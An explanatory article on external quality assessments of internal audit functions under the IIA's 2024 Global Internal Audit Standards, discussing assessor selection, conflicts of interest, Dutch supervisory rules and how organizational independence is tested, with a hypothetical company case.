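# External Quality Assessments as Evidence That an Internal Audit Function Is Independent

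## What an external quality assessment is

An external quality assessment is a review of an organization's internal audit function by a qualified assessor from outside the organization, who compares the function's position, methods and work with a set of professional standards and gives a rating. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, writes those standards. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require every internal audit function to have an assessment at least once every five years. The result goes to the organization's board. Outsiders who see it may want to use it as evidence that the internal auditors are independent of the managers they audit.

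### Internal audit and its two reporting lines

Internal auditors examine how an organization governs itself, manages risk and runs its controls, which are the routines that should prevent or catch errors, fraud and breaches of the law. Each piece of their work is called an engagement. An engagement might test whether large payments get the required second signature, and it ends in a report that lists the findings, who is responsible for fixing them and by when. The auditors may be employees, an outside firm's staff under contract, or a mixture. The person who leads them is called the chief audit executive, whatever their actual job title.

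Internal auditors work for the organization whose managers they audit, so they usually have two reporting lines. Functional reporting, which is accountability for the audit work itself, goes to the board, meaning the organization's highest governing body or its audit committee. Administrative reporting covers day-to-day matters and usually goes to a member of management. The IIA recommends that this be the chief executive, but accepts another senior officer if there are safeguards. *Standards Update Mapping new to old* shows that the previous edition of the Standards called the same arrangement a "dual-reporting relationship".

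A chief audit executive might take the annual audit plan to the audit committee and submit travel expenses to the chief executive. The IIA also places the processes for approving the function's budget and reviewing the chief audit executive's performance under this administrative reporting line, and a manager involved in either has some leverage over the auditor.

If an organization has no board of any kind, the IIA defines "board" as whoever acts as the highest governing body, such as the head of the organization or senior management. A chief audit executive there can report functionally "to the board" and still answer to a manager.

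Organizational independence concerns where the internal audit function sits in the organization, and means freedom from conditions that would impair its ability to work without bias. The IIA gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury department, which reports to the same officer. This arrangement is a problem even if everyone involved is honest. Objectivity is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. An auditor who ran the payroll office until last spring and now audits it has an objectivity problem, and the IIA presumes an impairment for 12 months after the auditor gives up the earlier responsibility. Assigning a different auditor solves the payroll problem but not the treasury one, which requires changing the reporting line or having someone from outside do the work.

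### The Standards and the quality program

The assessor evaluates the internal audit function against the Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect on 9 January 2025, a year after publication. The Standards have five domains. The first states the purpose of internal auditing, and the other four contain 15 principles, with 52 standards grouped under them.

| Domain | Principles | Number of standards | Subject |
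|---|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose of Internal Auditing | – | – | What internal audit is for |
| II. Ethics and Professionalism | 1–5 | 13 | Integrity, objectivity, competency, due care, confidentiality |
| III. Governing the Internal Audit Function | 6–8 | 9 | Mandate from the board, independent position, board oversight |
| IV. Managing the Internal Audit Function | 9–12 | 16 | Strategy and planning, resources, communication, quality |
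| V. Performing Internal Audit Services | 13–15 | 14 | Planning, carrying out and reporting engagements |

Each standard sets out requirements, which use the word "must", followed by non-mandatory considerations and examples of evidence that would show conformance. Domain III also has "essential conditions", which are activities the IIA expects of the board or senior management.

An external quality assessment covers the purpose statement, the 15 principles and each of the 52 standards, according to the Australian institute's *Factsheet Quality Pre Assessment 2026*. One of the 52, Standard 7.1, is about organizational independence. Several other standards in Domain III bear on it, and three standards cover objectivity, but most of the rest concern such things as training, budgeting, work programs and writing up findings. A single verdict on the whole function therefore mostly reflects matters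 other than independence.

The external assessment is part of a quality assurance and improvement program, which Standard 8.3 requires the chief audit executive to maintain. Standard 12.1 covers the internal part of the program, which consists of ongoing monitoring and periodic self-assessment. Ongoing monitoring is largely ordinary supervision, in which a senior auditor reviews the plan, working papers and report of each engagement. In a periodic self-assessment, the function checks itself against every standard. Standard 12.1 sets no interval for self-assessments, but the IIA's *Establishing a Quality Assurance and Improvement Program*, a manual chapter for the previous edition of the standards, recommends doing them at least yearly. The chief audit executive must report the internal results to the board and senior management at least once a year. The IIA's *Quality Assurance and Improvement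 Program (QAIP)* also counts the standards on performance measurement (12.2) and engagement supervision (12.3) as parts of the program.

Standard 8.4 adds a requirement for outside review. An internal audit function can meet it with a full external assessment or with a self-assessment that an outsider validates. The chief audit executive and the board both help choose the outsider.

The internal and external assessments overlap. Under Standard 12.1, the external assessor evaluates the function's internal assessments as part of the review. According to the IIA's manual chapter, the assessor may use the self-assessment report as a basis, and in an effective program should end up affirming what the chief audit executive has already measured. This is a sensible way to run a quality program, but it means the external review may start from the function's own account of itself.

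### The five-year rule

The IIA's first Standards, in 1978, called for an external assessment every three years, an interval chosen to match guidance from the US government's audit office. The 2002 revision lengthened the interval to five years because, according to the IIA's *The Framework for Quality Assurance*, that was "more appropriate for an internal audit activity".

The 2024 rewrite of the Standards kept the five-year interval, but the IIA dropped a proposed limit on self-assessment. The draft would have let a function use the self-assessment route no more than once in ten years, so at least every second review would have been a full external one. According to the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024), 53 percent of the 433 people who rated the draft requirements of Standard 8.4 disagreed with them, and 35 percent agreed. Those ratings covered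 more than the ten-year limit. Many people objected to the cost for small functions or to new training and certification rules for assessors, and another group wanted assessments more often than every five years. Without the limit, a function can go for decades without a full external assessment, provided that an outsider validates its self-assessment every five years.

According to the IIA's *Quality services frequently asked questions*, functions with a review due in 2025 could bring it forward to 2024 and use the 2017 edition of the Standards. An assessment from 2024 is not due for renewal until 2029, so a current, favourable assessment may be based on the 2017 edition.

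The five years start when the function formally adopts the Standards, according to the IIA's *When should our internal audit activity have an external QA?* The date can be shown by audit committee minutes, a change to the charter (the document that sets out the function's authority), or the first use of the phrase "conducted in conformance with the Standards" in audit reports. Adoption generally coincides with the creation of the function, but it can come later. After a merger, the IIA counts from the surviving function's first adoption or its latest external assessment, whichever is more recent. Outsourcing the work does not restart the five years. In its answer on outsourcing, the IIA counts first from the founding of the function and then from adoption, which leaves some doubt about functions that adopted late. If the period runs from adoption, a function that has existed for twelve years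 and adopted the Standards three years ago is not overdue, even if no outsider has ever assessed it.

The review also covers less than the five years between assessments. According to the IIA, assessment teams usually pick working papers from about the past year. A report dated 2022 is therefore mainly evidence about engagements from 2021 and 2022, though it would still be in date in late 2026.

### When a function may say that it conforms

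Auditors may, but need not, state in an audit report that their work conformed with the Standards. If it did not conform, Standard 15.1 requires them to disclose which standard they missed, why, and how this affected their findings. The IIA had drafted a rule that every report should state whether the work conformed, but withdrew it after objections. Some commenters thought it unlikely that internal audit functions would report their own nonconformance.

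The evidence a function needs before it can claim to conform with the Standards depends on how long it has been under them. In its first five years, a function may make the claim before it has had an external assessment. The IIA allows this if supervision and the quality program support the claim, any gap analysis (a preliminary comparison with the Standards) has shown no material discrepancy, and the organization has committed to an external assessment in time. After five years, the function needs a completed assessment with one of the top two of four ratings. A signed contract for a late assessment is not enough. A function that misses the deadline may not make the claim in its reports or charter, and a chief audit executive who makes it anyway risks disciplinary sanctions from the IIA.

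Elsewhere in the same set of answers, the IIA says that no function can be in conformance without an external assessment, and it makes no exception for new functions. The more lenient reading is probably right, because it matches the 2017 edition, reprinted in the IIA's manual, which expected external results only from functions at least five years old.

The phrase in an audit report is therefore weak evidence of an outside review. It can appear for up to five years before anyone from outside has tested it, and that period may have started with the phrase's first use. A reader who wants to rely on an external assessment has to ask for it.

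A function that receives one of the two lower ratings may not claim conformance until the audit committee is satisfied that it has dealt with the deficiencies. The IIA recommends a follow-up assessment at that point but does not require one, so a claim of conformance after a poor rating may rest on the committee's judgment alone.

### Who has to follow the Standards

The IIA writes its Standards for anyone who provides internal audit services, in any sector and at organizations of any size. But it is a professional association, so it cannot force a company to have good internal auditors, or any at all. Legal requirements come from other sources and vary considerably in strictness.

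According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), Section 303A.07(c) of the New York Stock Exchange's manual requires a listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments. The rule does not require the company to adopt the IIA's Standards or to have an outsider assess the function. Newly listed companies have a year to comply, and in August 2026 the exchange proposed to give them five, according to *IPOs* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. Under that proposal, a company that took all five years and only then adopted the Standards could reach its tenth year on the exchange before its first external assessment was due.

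Texas goes much further with its state agencies. Section 2102.011 of the Texas Government Code, *Internal Audit Standards*, requires conformity with US government auditing standards and with the IIA's standards and code of ethics, though it still uses the older names for the IIA documents. The code's *Duties of Internal Auditor* requires each agency's auditor to take part periodically in a "comprehensive external peer review". The auditor must report directly to the agency's governing board or, if there is none, to its administrator.

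An organization not covered by such a law can still choose to adopt the Standards, but its audit charter must then include a commitment to them. Because the organization took on the five-year review voluntarily, an outsider cannot cite a legal rule if the review never happens.

### Financial audits and certificates

An external quality assessment is different from the annual audit of a company's financial statements, though people easily confuse the two. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, which a quality assessor does not do. The IIA lists auditing the organization's financial statements among the relationships that may impair an assessor's independence.

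A certifier checks a product or management system against a specification, whereas an external quality assessor checks the internal auditors whose job is to examine such things. An organization with poor controls could still receive a favourable assessment if its internal auditors had found the weaknesses and reported them properly. The IIA ties each assessment to a single organization, so when one firm runs internal audit for several clients, each client's function needs its own assessment.

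## Who carries out the assessment, and who chooses them

The chief audit executive plans the external assessment and selects the assessor, subject to the board's approval. The person whose function is under review therefore has a large say in who reviews it. How much this matters depends on how closely the board examines the plan and how much of the work the assessor does first-hand.

### What Standard 8.4 requires

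Under Standard 8.4, the chief audit executive must develop a plan for the assessment and discuss it with the board. According to the IIA, the board must then review and approve the plan, which should cover the scope and frequency of assessments and the assessor's competencies, qualifications and independence. If the function wants to assess itself and have an outsider validate the result, the plan should explain why. The organization under review pays for the assessment. The board should receive the complete results directly from the assessor, generally with the function's plans for dealing with the findings.

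Direct delivery prevents a chief audit executive from passing on a more favorable summary. But some reports that are still current date from the previous edition, when practice could differ. In the IIA's *Self-Assessment with Independent Validation*, a chapter of the assessors' manual for that edition, the chief audit executive issues the final report of a validated self-assessment to senior management and the board.

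The draft Standards released for consultation in 2023 included requirements for what boards "must" do, and commenters objected that internal auditors cannot control a board. Of the 205 people who rated the draft principle on the board's authorization of internal audit, 34 percent disagreed with it, one of the highest figures for any principle. In response, the IIA turned the board's requirements into essential conditions and addressed the remaining requirements to the chief audit executive. The IIA has no authority over boards in any case, so a board that approves the plan without reading it faces no penalty from the profession.

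### Who qualifies as an assessor

The only qualification Standard 8.4 requires is that at least one person on the team hold an active Certified Internal Auditor designation, which the IIA itself awards. The non-mandatory considerations for implementation suggest experience with the Standards, the organization's industry, leading an internal audit function and earlier external assessments. They also suggest recognized training and a statement from each team member that they have no conflicts of interest.

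One of the IIA's answers presents these extra items as suggestions, but others say that the team "must collectively include" them. The first is almost certainly correct, because the IIA moved several draft requirements for assessors into the considerations after the consultation. A team can therefore meet the qualification rule with one certified member, even if nobody on it has assessed an internal audit function before. The IIA offers assessors a certificate course with an exam, but it does not certify the people or firms that carry out assessments.

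The assessor must also be independent, and again most of the detail is in the considerations. IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2025) lists the relationships that a chief audit executive should take into account:

- past employment at the organization
- auditing its financial statements
- providing services to its internal audit function
- personal relationships
- past or planned participation in the function's internal quality assessments
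- advising the organization on governance, risk management, controls, financial reporting or other areas

The assessor's expected future relationships also count. None of these relationships automatically disqualifies an assessor, and none has a fixed waiting period. Even using the firm that audits the organization's accounts is only "a potential conflict of interest", according to the IIA.

An assessor cannot come from another department of the same organization, or from its parent company, an affiliate or a body that regularly oversees it. Two audit functions in the same tier of government cannot review each other if they report to the same chief audit executive.

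Reciprocal reviews between two organizations also fail, because each has a reason to go easy on the other. The IIA accepts peer review among three or more organizations. The first can assess the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so that nobody reviews their own reviewer. This weakens the incentive to trade favours without removing it, since the members may know each other well and will need each other again in five years. The IIA concedes that people may question the independence of such a group. For the public sector, it recommends that an independent validator check the peer review. This recommendation is relevant to Texas agencies, whose auditors must by law take part in a peer review.

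### How much the outsider sees

Peer review is a way of staffing either a full external assessment or a self-assessment with independent validation without hiring a firm.

| | Full external assessment | Self-assessment with independent validation | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | The outside team | The internal audit function | Depends on which form the group uses |
| Cost | Highest fee, less work for the function | Lower fee, much more work for the function | Mainly staff time, since members assess one another |
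| What the outsider sees first-hand | Audit files the team selects, survey answers, interviews | The function's own tests and conclusions, a smaller set of files, survey answers, interviews | Depends on which form the group uses |
| Main weakness | The assessor may have other business with the client | The outsider starts from the function's account of itself | The assessors are colleagues in a small group |

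In a validated self-assessment, the function's own team fills in the planning guides, sends out the surveys, tests the audit files, rates the function against the Standards and drafts the report. The outsider receives all this before visiting, then repeats a sample of the tests on site, holds interviews and decides whether to accept the conclusions. According to the IIA's manual chapter, the function completes "nearly all of the work", and the outsider needs much less time on site than a full team would. An outsider who disagrees can say so in the report.

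A full assessment and a validation differ less than one might expect in how many sets of working papers the outsider reads. For a full assessment, the IIA's rule of thumb is 10 to 20 percent of audits, with a minimum of two or three sets from the past year. For a validation, it prefers two or three sets that the function has already reviewed and two or three that it has not. At a function that completes 40 audits a year, a full team would read four to eight sets and a validator four to six. At one that completes 200, the full team would read 20 to 40 and the validator still four to six. At a very small function, the validator might read more than the full team. The larger difference is that a full team forms its own view of each standard, while a validator mostly decides whether to accept a view someone else has formed.

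Interviews are also more useful than audit files for learning whether management controls the auditors, and a validated self-assessment can do fairly well on them. Under the earlier manual, the validator had to interview at least the chair of the board committee that oversees internal audit, the chief executive, the manager to whom the chief audit executive reports administratively (if that is someone else) and the partner at the external audit firm. These interviews covered both reporting lines. But the chief audit executive helped arrange any others and agreed with the validator on who would receive the surveys, although the answers normally went straight to the validator. In its current sales material, the IIA promises interviews with "selected senior management" for a validation but doesn't mention the board, so a reader should check that the validator spoke to a board member.

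### What commenters said in 2023

The people who rated the unpopular draft of Standard 8.4 chose to do so from a long list of optional questions, so they probably had the strongest views on it. Many were presumably internal auditors who would have to pay for and undergo an assessment.

The contested rules required assessors to complete IIA-approved training and at least one of them to be a Certified Internal Auditor. The IIA kept the certification rule and moved other assessor requirements into the considerations. This change and the end of the ten-year limit gave functions more choice but left outside readers with less assurance about who had done the work. The IIA did not consult again on the revised text, partly because it judged the Standards no stricter than the draft.

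Another complaint was that assessors would treat the non-mandatory guidance as a checklist. Opinion was more favourable on the draft considerations for Standard 8.4 (43 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed) than on its requirements. The IIA renamed the sections on evidence "Examples of Evidence of Conformance" throughout the Standards, and worked with the team writing the new assessment manual to keep requirements and suggestions apart. This separation makes it harder for a rigid assessor to fault a function whose arrangements for independence are unusual but sound, but it also gives a lenient assessor more discretion.

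### Conflicts of interest

A chief audit executive who selects the assessor will usually want a good rating, and an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to give one. On independence, though, the chief audit executive's interests are mixed. A finding that the chief financial officer controls the audit budget is a criticism of management and the board more than of the auditors. A chief audit executive who has been losing arguments over the budget may welcome that finding from an outsider. One who owes the job to the chief financial officer probably will not, and is also most likely to choose an undemanding assessor.

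The assessor's employer may have commercial interests beyond the fee. A firm that supplies staff to the internal audit function would be reviewing its own people's work, and a firm that hopes to win such a contract next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. IIA-Australia expects assessors to give their own opinion, uninfluenced by their firm's commercial interests. An outsider cannot check whether they do, and planned sales are especially hard to see because only the firm knows about them.

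The professional institutes have a conflict of their own. The IIA writes the Standards, publishes the assessors' manual and awards the one qualification that at least one member of every team must hold. It also sells full assessments, validations and gap assessments, which are preparatory reviews to identify what a function needs to fix. The IIA advertises the gap assessment as a way to "maximize your opportunity to earn a Full Achievement rating", the highest of four ratings, and reports the results to the chief audit executive. The Chartered IIA, the British institute, offers a similar mix. In *Quality Services evolved*, it promises clients for validated self-assessments that it will "guide and challenge" their team throughout, so that the conclusions can withstand independent scrutiny, which it also provides as part of the same service.

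Preparatory reviews also affect what the board learns. According to IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2026), functions do not generally share the report of such a review with the audit committee. The factsheet also states that chief audit executives who commission one are more likely to get a higher rating later, though it supports this with comments from participants rather than figures. If that is right, a board may see a good rating without learning what the assessor found in the preparatory review.

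Hiring the same provider for both the preparatory gap assessment and the external assessment may also impair the provider's independence under the IIA's own guidance. The IIA counts a gap assessment as one of the function's periodic internal assessments, and it lists participation in internal assessments among the relationships that may impair an assessor's independence. IIA-Australia presents the two reviews as stages of one process and does not call for a different assessor at the second stage.

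The IIA also sells validation of top ratings given by other assessors. A function that reaches Full Achievement can receive an IIA certification, with a plaque and a digital badge to print on its audit reports, but only if IIA Quality Services did the full assessment or validated one done by another provider. Validated self-assessments do not qualify.

### The case for the arrangement

Few people outside the profession know the Standards well enough to assess a function against them. The IIA's assessors include people who led internal audit functions for more than 20 years, and one who worked on the 2024 manual. They can also compare a function's results with a database of results from others. The Chartered IIA, the British institute, says in an older page, *EQA frequently asked questions*, that it is "ideally placed" to do assessments because it is the standard-setter. That role does at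 least put it in a good position to know what a standard means. The same page describes an assessment as a review of processes and practices, "not an audit of the auditors", which suggests a friendlier exercise than some outside readers will have in mind.

Preparatory reviews can also help. Participants told IIA-Australia that the review showed them what they did not know and made them fix things quickly. If a gap assessment leads a company to move its chief audit executive's administrative reporting line from the chief financial officer to the chief executive, the function becomes more independent, even if the company only wanted a better rating. Adding a sentence to the charter would improve independence less.

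Having the chief audit executive choose the assessor is more defensible than it looks, because the alternatives also have drawbacks. If management chose, it would be selecting who judges internal audit's independence from management. The board could run the selection itself, and Standard 8.4 does not prevent it from taking a leading role, but many audit committees would need the chief audit executive's advice on who is competent.

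The remaining argument is that the profession can discipline its members. The IIA can sanction a chief audit executive who falsely claims conformance, and a certified assessor could lose their certification. A consultant with no ties to the profession would risk only their reputation. But discipline works only if someone checks the assessor's work, and the Standards don't provide for routine checks.

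Expertise is a good reason to use experienced internal auditors as assessors, but a much weaker reason to let the same organization prepare a client for the assessment and then carry it out.

### The Dutch rules

IIA Netherlands' *Regulations Concerning External Quality Assessment of Internal Audit Functions* (2024), which its members adopted on 13 May 2024, make a Quality Assessments Supervisory Authority responsible for routinely checking assessors. Each year the authority decides which internal audit functions must be assessed the following year and notifies them by October. It can postpone an assessment once, for up to a year.

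The function still chooses and pays the assessor, but it must choose from a list on the institute's website. The authority checks that the person responsible for the assessment has worked as a chief audit executive or at an equivalent level, and is close enough to the work to judge the team's findings. Everyone on the team who makes judgments must have taken the institute's course on quality reviews. These rules require some of what the IIA moved into its non-mandatory considerations.

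The conflict rule covers the current and the previous calendar year. During that time the assessor should not have audited the organization's financial statements, supported its internal audit function or advised it on internal audit, controls, governance, risk management or compliance. Work that ended in December 2025 is old enough for an assessment at any time in 2027, so the minimum gap ranges from about one year to almost two, depending on the month of the assessment. An assessor with a conflict can still go ahead if the chief audit executive arranges safeguards and both the engagement letter and the report describe them. The reader of a Dutch report should therefore at least find out about the conflict.

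The authority must receive the full report within a month after the assessment is completed, whatever the outcome. It analyses the report, and can interview the assessor and ask for the assessment file. The assessor has to agree to this in writing beforehand. If the authority concludes that the assessor did the job badly, it informs the institute's board, which decides what to do. The authority also issues IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines* for scoring, which are meant to keep the outcome the same whoever does the assessment.

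A function that conforms only partially, or not at all, must correct the shortcomings within 12 months and be reassessed. The IIA's own guidance only recommends a follow-up. If the function fails again, the authority advises the institute's board on sanctions, and the board can start disciplinary proceedings against the chief audit executive or end that person's membership. The authority publishes the names of organizations with a positive assessment, so an outsider can check a claim without asking the organization.

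All of this takes place inside the profession. The board of IIA Netherlands appoints the authority's members from the institute's membership, and the authority reports to that board. A board member attends the authority's meetings, and the institute's office provides staff support. The authority's members may not work for an assessing firm, which removes the most direct conflict, but they are still internal auditors supervising reviews of other internal auditors. The institute can apply its rules to an organization only through a chief audit executive who is a member, so expelling that executive, the heaviest sanction, also ends its hold over the organization.

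The Dutch rules are looser than the IIA's about who delivers the assessment report. They have the chief audit executive pass it to the management board and the audit committee, whereas the IIA expects the assessor to report directly to the board.

### Signs that the assessor was poorly placed to be critical

If both the internal audit team and the outside assessor signed the report, it is a validated self-assessment, even if the cover labels it differently. The board should have approved the reason for choosing that form, and its minutes may record this. A report addressed only to the chief audit executive is a worse sign, because it suggests that the assessor treated the person under review as the client.

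The next step is to compare the assessor's firm with the other firms named in the organization's annual report, which will include the firm that audits the accounts and sometimes the one that supplies internal audit staff. A statement of independence should cover the firm as well as the individuals, and should mention past work and any preparatory review. A statement that discloses a conflict and explains the safeguards is better than no statement, because without one the reader can't tell whether anyone checked for conflicts. For a peer review, the report should make clear that at least three organizations take part and that the assessor's organization and the one being assessed have not simply reviewed each other.

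The list of interviews can show whether the assessor was able to hear criticism of management. It should include the chair of the audit committee and the manager the chief audit executive reports to. If it includes only executives the chief audit executive suggested, the assessor may not have spoken to anyone with a reason to complain.

The recommendations are a weaker clue to the assessor's independence. The board and senior management control the budget, the reporting line and the chief audit executive's appointment, so a critical assessor will sometimes have advice for them. If every recommendation is for the internal auditors, the organization's arrangements may be sound, or the assessor may have avoided criticizing the people who approve the next contract.

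## How the assessor tests organizational independence

An assessor tests organizational independence by working through Standard 7.1, which IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines* (2024) split into 21 requirements. Nine are duties of the chief audit executive, such as confirming to the board each year that the function is independent. The other twelve are essential conditions, seven for the board and five for senior management, covering matters such as who can appoint or remove the chief audit executive.

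Some of the evidence, such as a charter clause that lets the audit committee decide on the chief audit executive's removal, shows only that a rule exists. Minutes of a meeting at which the committee refused the chief executive's request to dismiss the chief audit executive would show how the committee acted. An outside reader mostly wants to know about conduct, but evidence of rules is much easier to collect.

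Under a hypothetical company's charter, the chief audit executive reports functionally to the audit committee and administratively to the chief executive. In practice, the chief executive has handed the administrative side to the chief financial officer, who sets the chief audit executive's annual bonus. Last November, the chief financial officer asked the chief audit executive to drop an audit of customer rebates from the draft plan for the coming year because the finance team would be busy with a new accounting system. The chief audit executive agreed. The audit committee approved the plan in December without knowing that it had ever included the rebates audit.

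### From the document request to the closing meeting

The IIA's manual for the current Standards, the *Quality Assessment Manual, 2024 Edition*, costs non-members $350 as an e-book. A free chapter from the previous edition, *Full External Assessment*, sets out the stages of an assessment. The older chapter is probably still a good guide to the order of work, because it describes much the same fieldwork as IIA-Australia listed in 2026: interviews, surveys, a review of documents and an evaluation of working papers.

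The assessor first agrees on the scope and sends the chief audit executive a list of documents to provide and a set of planning guides to fill in. The two then meet or hold a call to decide whom the assessor will interview and who will receive the surveys, so the chief audit executive, who is under review, helps choose who gives evidence. One survey goes to executives and operating managers, and another to the internal audit staff.

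Before visiting, the assessor reads the documents and summarizes the survey answers. The chief audit executive also completes both surveys, predicting how each group will respond. In the interviews, the assessor asks about any large differences between the predictions and the actual answers. For example, if the chief audit executive expects the staff to agree that they can report bad news freely, but half of them disagree, the assessor would ask why.

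The visit typically lasts one to two weeks. The assessor interviews board members, executives, operating managers and internal auditors, preferably at the start, and reads working papers and any documents available only on site. The IIA considers the interviews among the most valuable parts of the visit, and it wants assessors to corroborate what they hear, with hard evidence if possible.

The assessor raises problems with the chief audit executive as they come up, so that the closing conference "should hold no surprises". The chief audit executive decides who attends the conference, with the assessor's advice, and later comments on the draft report and adds an action plan. This gives the function a fair chance to correct mistakes, but it also lets the chief audit executive try to persuade the assessor to soften a criticism before the board sees it. The newer rule on sending the results directly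 to the board does not prevent this.

Illinois state agencies follow a similar order. In the Illinois State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Full External Quality Assessment (EQA) Program* for chief internal auditors, the chief schedules the interviews, and surveys are optional. The version for assessors has them use any survey results to adjust their interview questions and then discuss the preliminary results with the chief. An assessor who skips the surveys cannot compare the chief's expectations with the survey answers. The state's *SIAAB Quality Assurance Review Coordination* page offers one sample survey for audit staff and another for the agency's chief executive and audit committee.

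### The annual confirmation and the charter

Under Standard 7.1, the chief audit executive must confirm the function's organizational independence to the board at least once a year. The confirmation must include any incidents that may have impaired independence and what the function did about them. The assessor usually looks for the confirmation in board minutes, a letter or a presentation.

A confirmation alone proves only that the chief audit executive made a statement. At the invented company, it was one line on a slide, written by someone whose bonus depended on the chief financial officer. A confirmation that describes a problem is better evidence. If it records that the payroll department withheld data for six weeks and that the committee chair got the data released, it shows that internal audit came under pressure and how the board responded.

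Several years of confirmations that report no incidents could mean that nobody interfered or that nobody reported it. The assessor can check the confirmations against the audit files. The IIA lists management's failure to provide information on time as an example of interference, so if a file shows three unanswered requests for the same data, that year's confirmation should mention them, or there should be an explanation of why it doesn't.

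The charter must record the reporting relationships and organizational position that the board has set for the internal audit function. The assessor tests this by reading the charter, finding the minutes in which the board approved it, and comparing the charter with the organization chart. The Illinois State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Detailed Test Matrix*, a form on which assessors of state agencies record their tests, adds a review of the function's communication and reporting practices and interviews with the chief executive and the audit committee.

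The charter and the organization chart show formal reporting lines, which may be out of date. The assessor can quickly test them by asking for the chief audit executive's latest expense claim and performance review and checking who signed them. At the invented company, the charter names the chief executive, but the chief financial officer would have signed both documents.

### Other jobs that the chief audit executive holds

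Chief audit executives sometimes run other departments, often compliance or risk management. The IIA gives the example of an organization too small to afford a separate compliance function. If such a role could impair internal audit's independence, the chief audit executive must discuss it with the board and senior management and advise them on safeguards.

If the role is permanent, the charter must describe it and the safeguards, and someone else, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board, must provide the assurance over that area. If the role is temporary, an independent third party must provide the assurance during the role and for 12 months afterwards, and the chief audit executive must have a plan for handing the work to management.

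The assessor can compare the chief audit executive's job description and the organization chart with the list of audit reports. If the chief audit executive ran compliance until March 2026 and the function's own team audited compliance in October 2026, the dates alone show a breach. A contract with an outside firm shows that the organization planned a safeguard, and the firm's finished report to the board shows that it worked at least once.

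Documents are most useful for detecting operational duties, because running a department leaves records that are hard to hide, such as signed policies and approved invoices. Illinois goes further than the IIA and forbids its state internal auditors to have any operational duties. The Illinois State Internal Audit Advisory Board therefore warns assessors that an extra role may break the law even if the charter describes it. Its matrix also includes a check that if the function audited something it had earlier advised on, different auditors did the two jobs.

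### What the board and management are expected to do

The IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the essential conditions among the main changes from the 2017 edition. That edition often stated or implied that boards should take certain actions but did not present them as essential to internal audit. The chief audit executive must now discuss the conditions with the board and senior management. Agendas, presentations, notes or minutes can show that this discussion took place but not that the board acted on it, so the assessor has to look at each condition separately.

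The board should give the chief audit executive opportunities to raise sensitive matters without senior management present. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. Minutes may record that a private session took place but contain little detail, so an assessor can learn more by asking the committee chair and the chief audit executive separately what they last discussed there. If both describe the same sensitive subject, the sessions are probably being used as intended. The IIA still expects the chief audit executive to tell senior management what was discussed unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the discussion concerned an executive's misconduct.

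If a Dutch audit committee indicates that it has no interest in the assessment report, IIA Netherlands requires the assessor to check this with the committee's chair and include it as a finding.

The board should authorize the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, with input from senior management. The assessor can look in the minutes for the decision, and for signs that committee members read résumés or interviewed candidates. This is evidence of how the committee acted, but it may be old. Minutes from an appointment nine years ago, for example, are weak evidence about the present committee. A recent departure is more informative, and the assessor should ask the committee chair who wanted it and why. If no chief audit executive has left, the assessor can confirm only that the rule on removal exists.

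The condition on pay gives the board only an advisory role. The board should "provide input" to senior management on the chief audit executive's performance evaluation and pay, and management should ask for that input, but management can still decide. The invented company would meet this condition even if the chief financial officer set the bonus, as long as someone asked the committee for its views and the committee gave them.

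To test whether pay arrangements compromise independence, the assessor needs the chief audit executive's pay letter and performance review, and some record of the committee's input, even if it is only an email from the chair. The assessor also needs the bonus criteria, because a bonus for completing the plan that the committee approved is less of a problem than one for helping the finance department meet its savings target. The Illinois matrix has no step on pay under Standard 7.1, but it lists the remuneration plan as possible evidence under Standard 2.2, which concerns objectivity, so an assessor may find a pay problem there.

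The board should work with senior management and the chief audit executive to keep the internal audit function free from interference when it chooses what to audit, does the work and reports the results. Under Standard 6.3, the board also approves the audit plan and the budget, and asks whether the function's work is restricted in any way.

The committee's approval of a budget is, on its own, weak evidence of independence. Minutes may record that the committee approved $2 million but not that the chief audit executive first asked for $2.6 million. The IIA lets the chief audit executive decide how much budget detail to give the board, so the committee may never have seen the first figure. The assessor should ask for the original request and any analysis of the gap between the plan and the staff available. IIA Netherlands expects the tension between a risk-based plan and the available capacity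 to be visible when the plan is reviewed.

The assessor can use the audit plan as a cross-check. Standard 9.4 requires the function to base its plan on a documented risk assessment, and the board must approve the plan and any significant changes. If the plan has no assurance engagement for a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must explain the omission to the board and senior management. The assessor can therefore compare the plan with the risk assessment, list the high-risk areas the plan omits, and look for the reasons in the board papers.

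### What the evidence would reveal at the invented company

| Evidence | The bonus | The rebates audit |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Misses it | Misses it |
| Annual confirmation | Misses it, unless the chief audit executive reported it as a possible impairment | Misses it, unless the chief audit executive reported it as an incident |
| Audit committee minutes | A clue, if the committee never discussed pay | Show only that the committee approved the final plan |
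| Pay letter and performance review | Reveal it | Miss it |
| Risk assessment compared with the plan | Misses it | Reveals a gap, if the function rated rebates as high-risk |
| Earlier drafts of the plan and related emails | Miss it | Reveal it |
| Working papers of completed audits | Miss it | Miss it, because no file exists for an audit that nobody did |
| Staff survey | May hint at the chief financial officer's influence | May hint at it |
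| Interviews | Reveal it, if the assessor asks who decides on pay | May reveal it, if the assessor speaks to whoever drafted the plan |

The assessor could establish the bonus arrangement from one well-chosen document. Judging how much the arrangement matters takes more work, because the chief financial officer's part in it is acceptable if the committee had a say in it too. The assessor would have to ask the committee chair, who might well answer that nobody had ever raised the subject.

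The missing audit is harder to find because the chief financial officer asked for the cut before the committee approved the plan. After approval, dropping the audit would probably have needed the committee's consent as a significant change, and the committee's papers would contain both versions. One possible impairment the IIA lists is an attempt by management to limit services that the board has already approved, which does not cover a cut to a draft. The cut may still be interference with the function's scope, but the chief financial officer can describe it as ordinary consultation, since the Standards require the function to consider senior management's views when it assesses risks.

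The chief audit executive's agreement also keeps the matter out of the record. Under Standard 8.1, a chief audit executive must give the board the facts of any disagreement with senior management about an engagement that may affect the function's work, but here there was no disagreement to report. The chief audit executive may have agreed because of the bonus, or because the new accounting system seemed a good reason to wait a year, and the assessor cannot tell which from documents.

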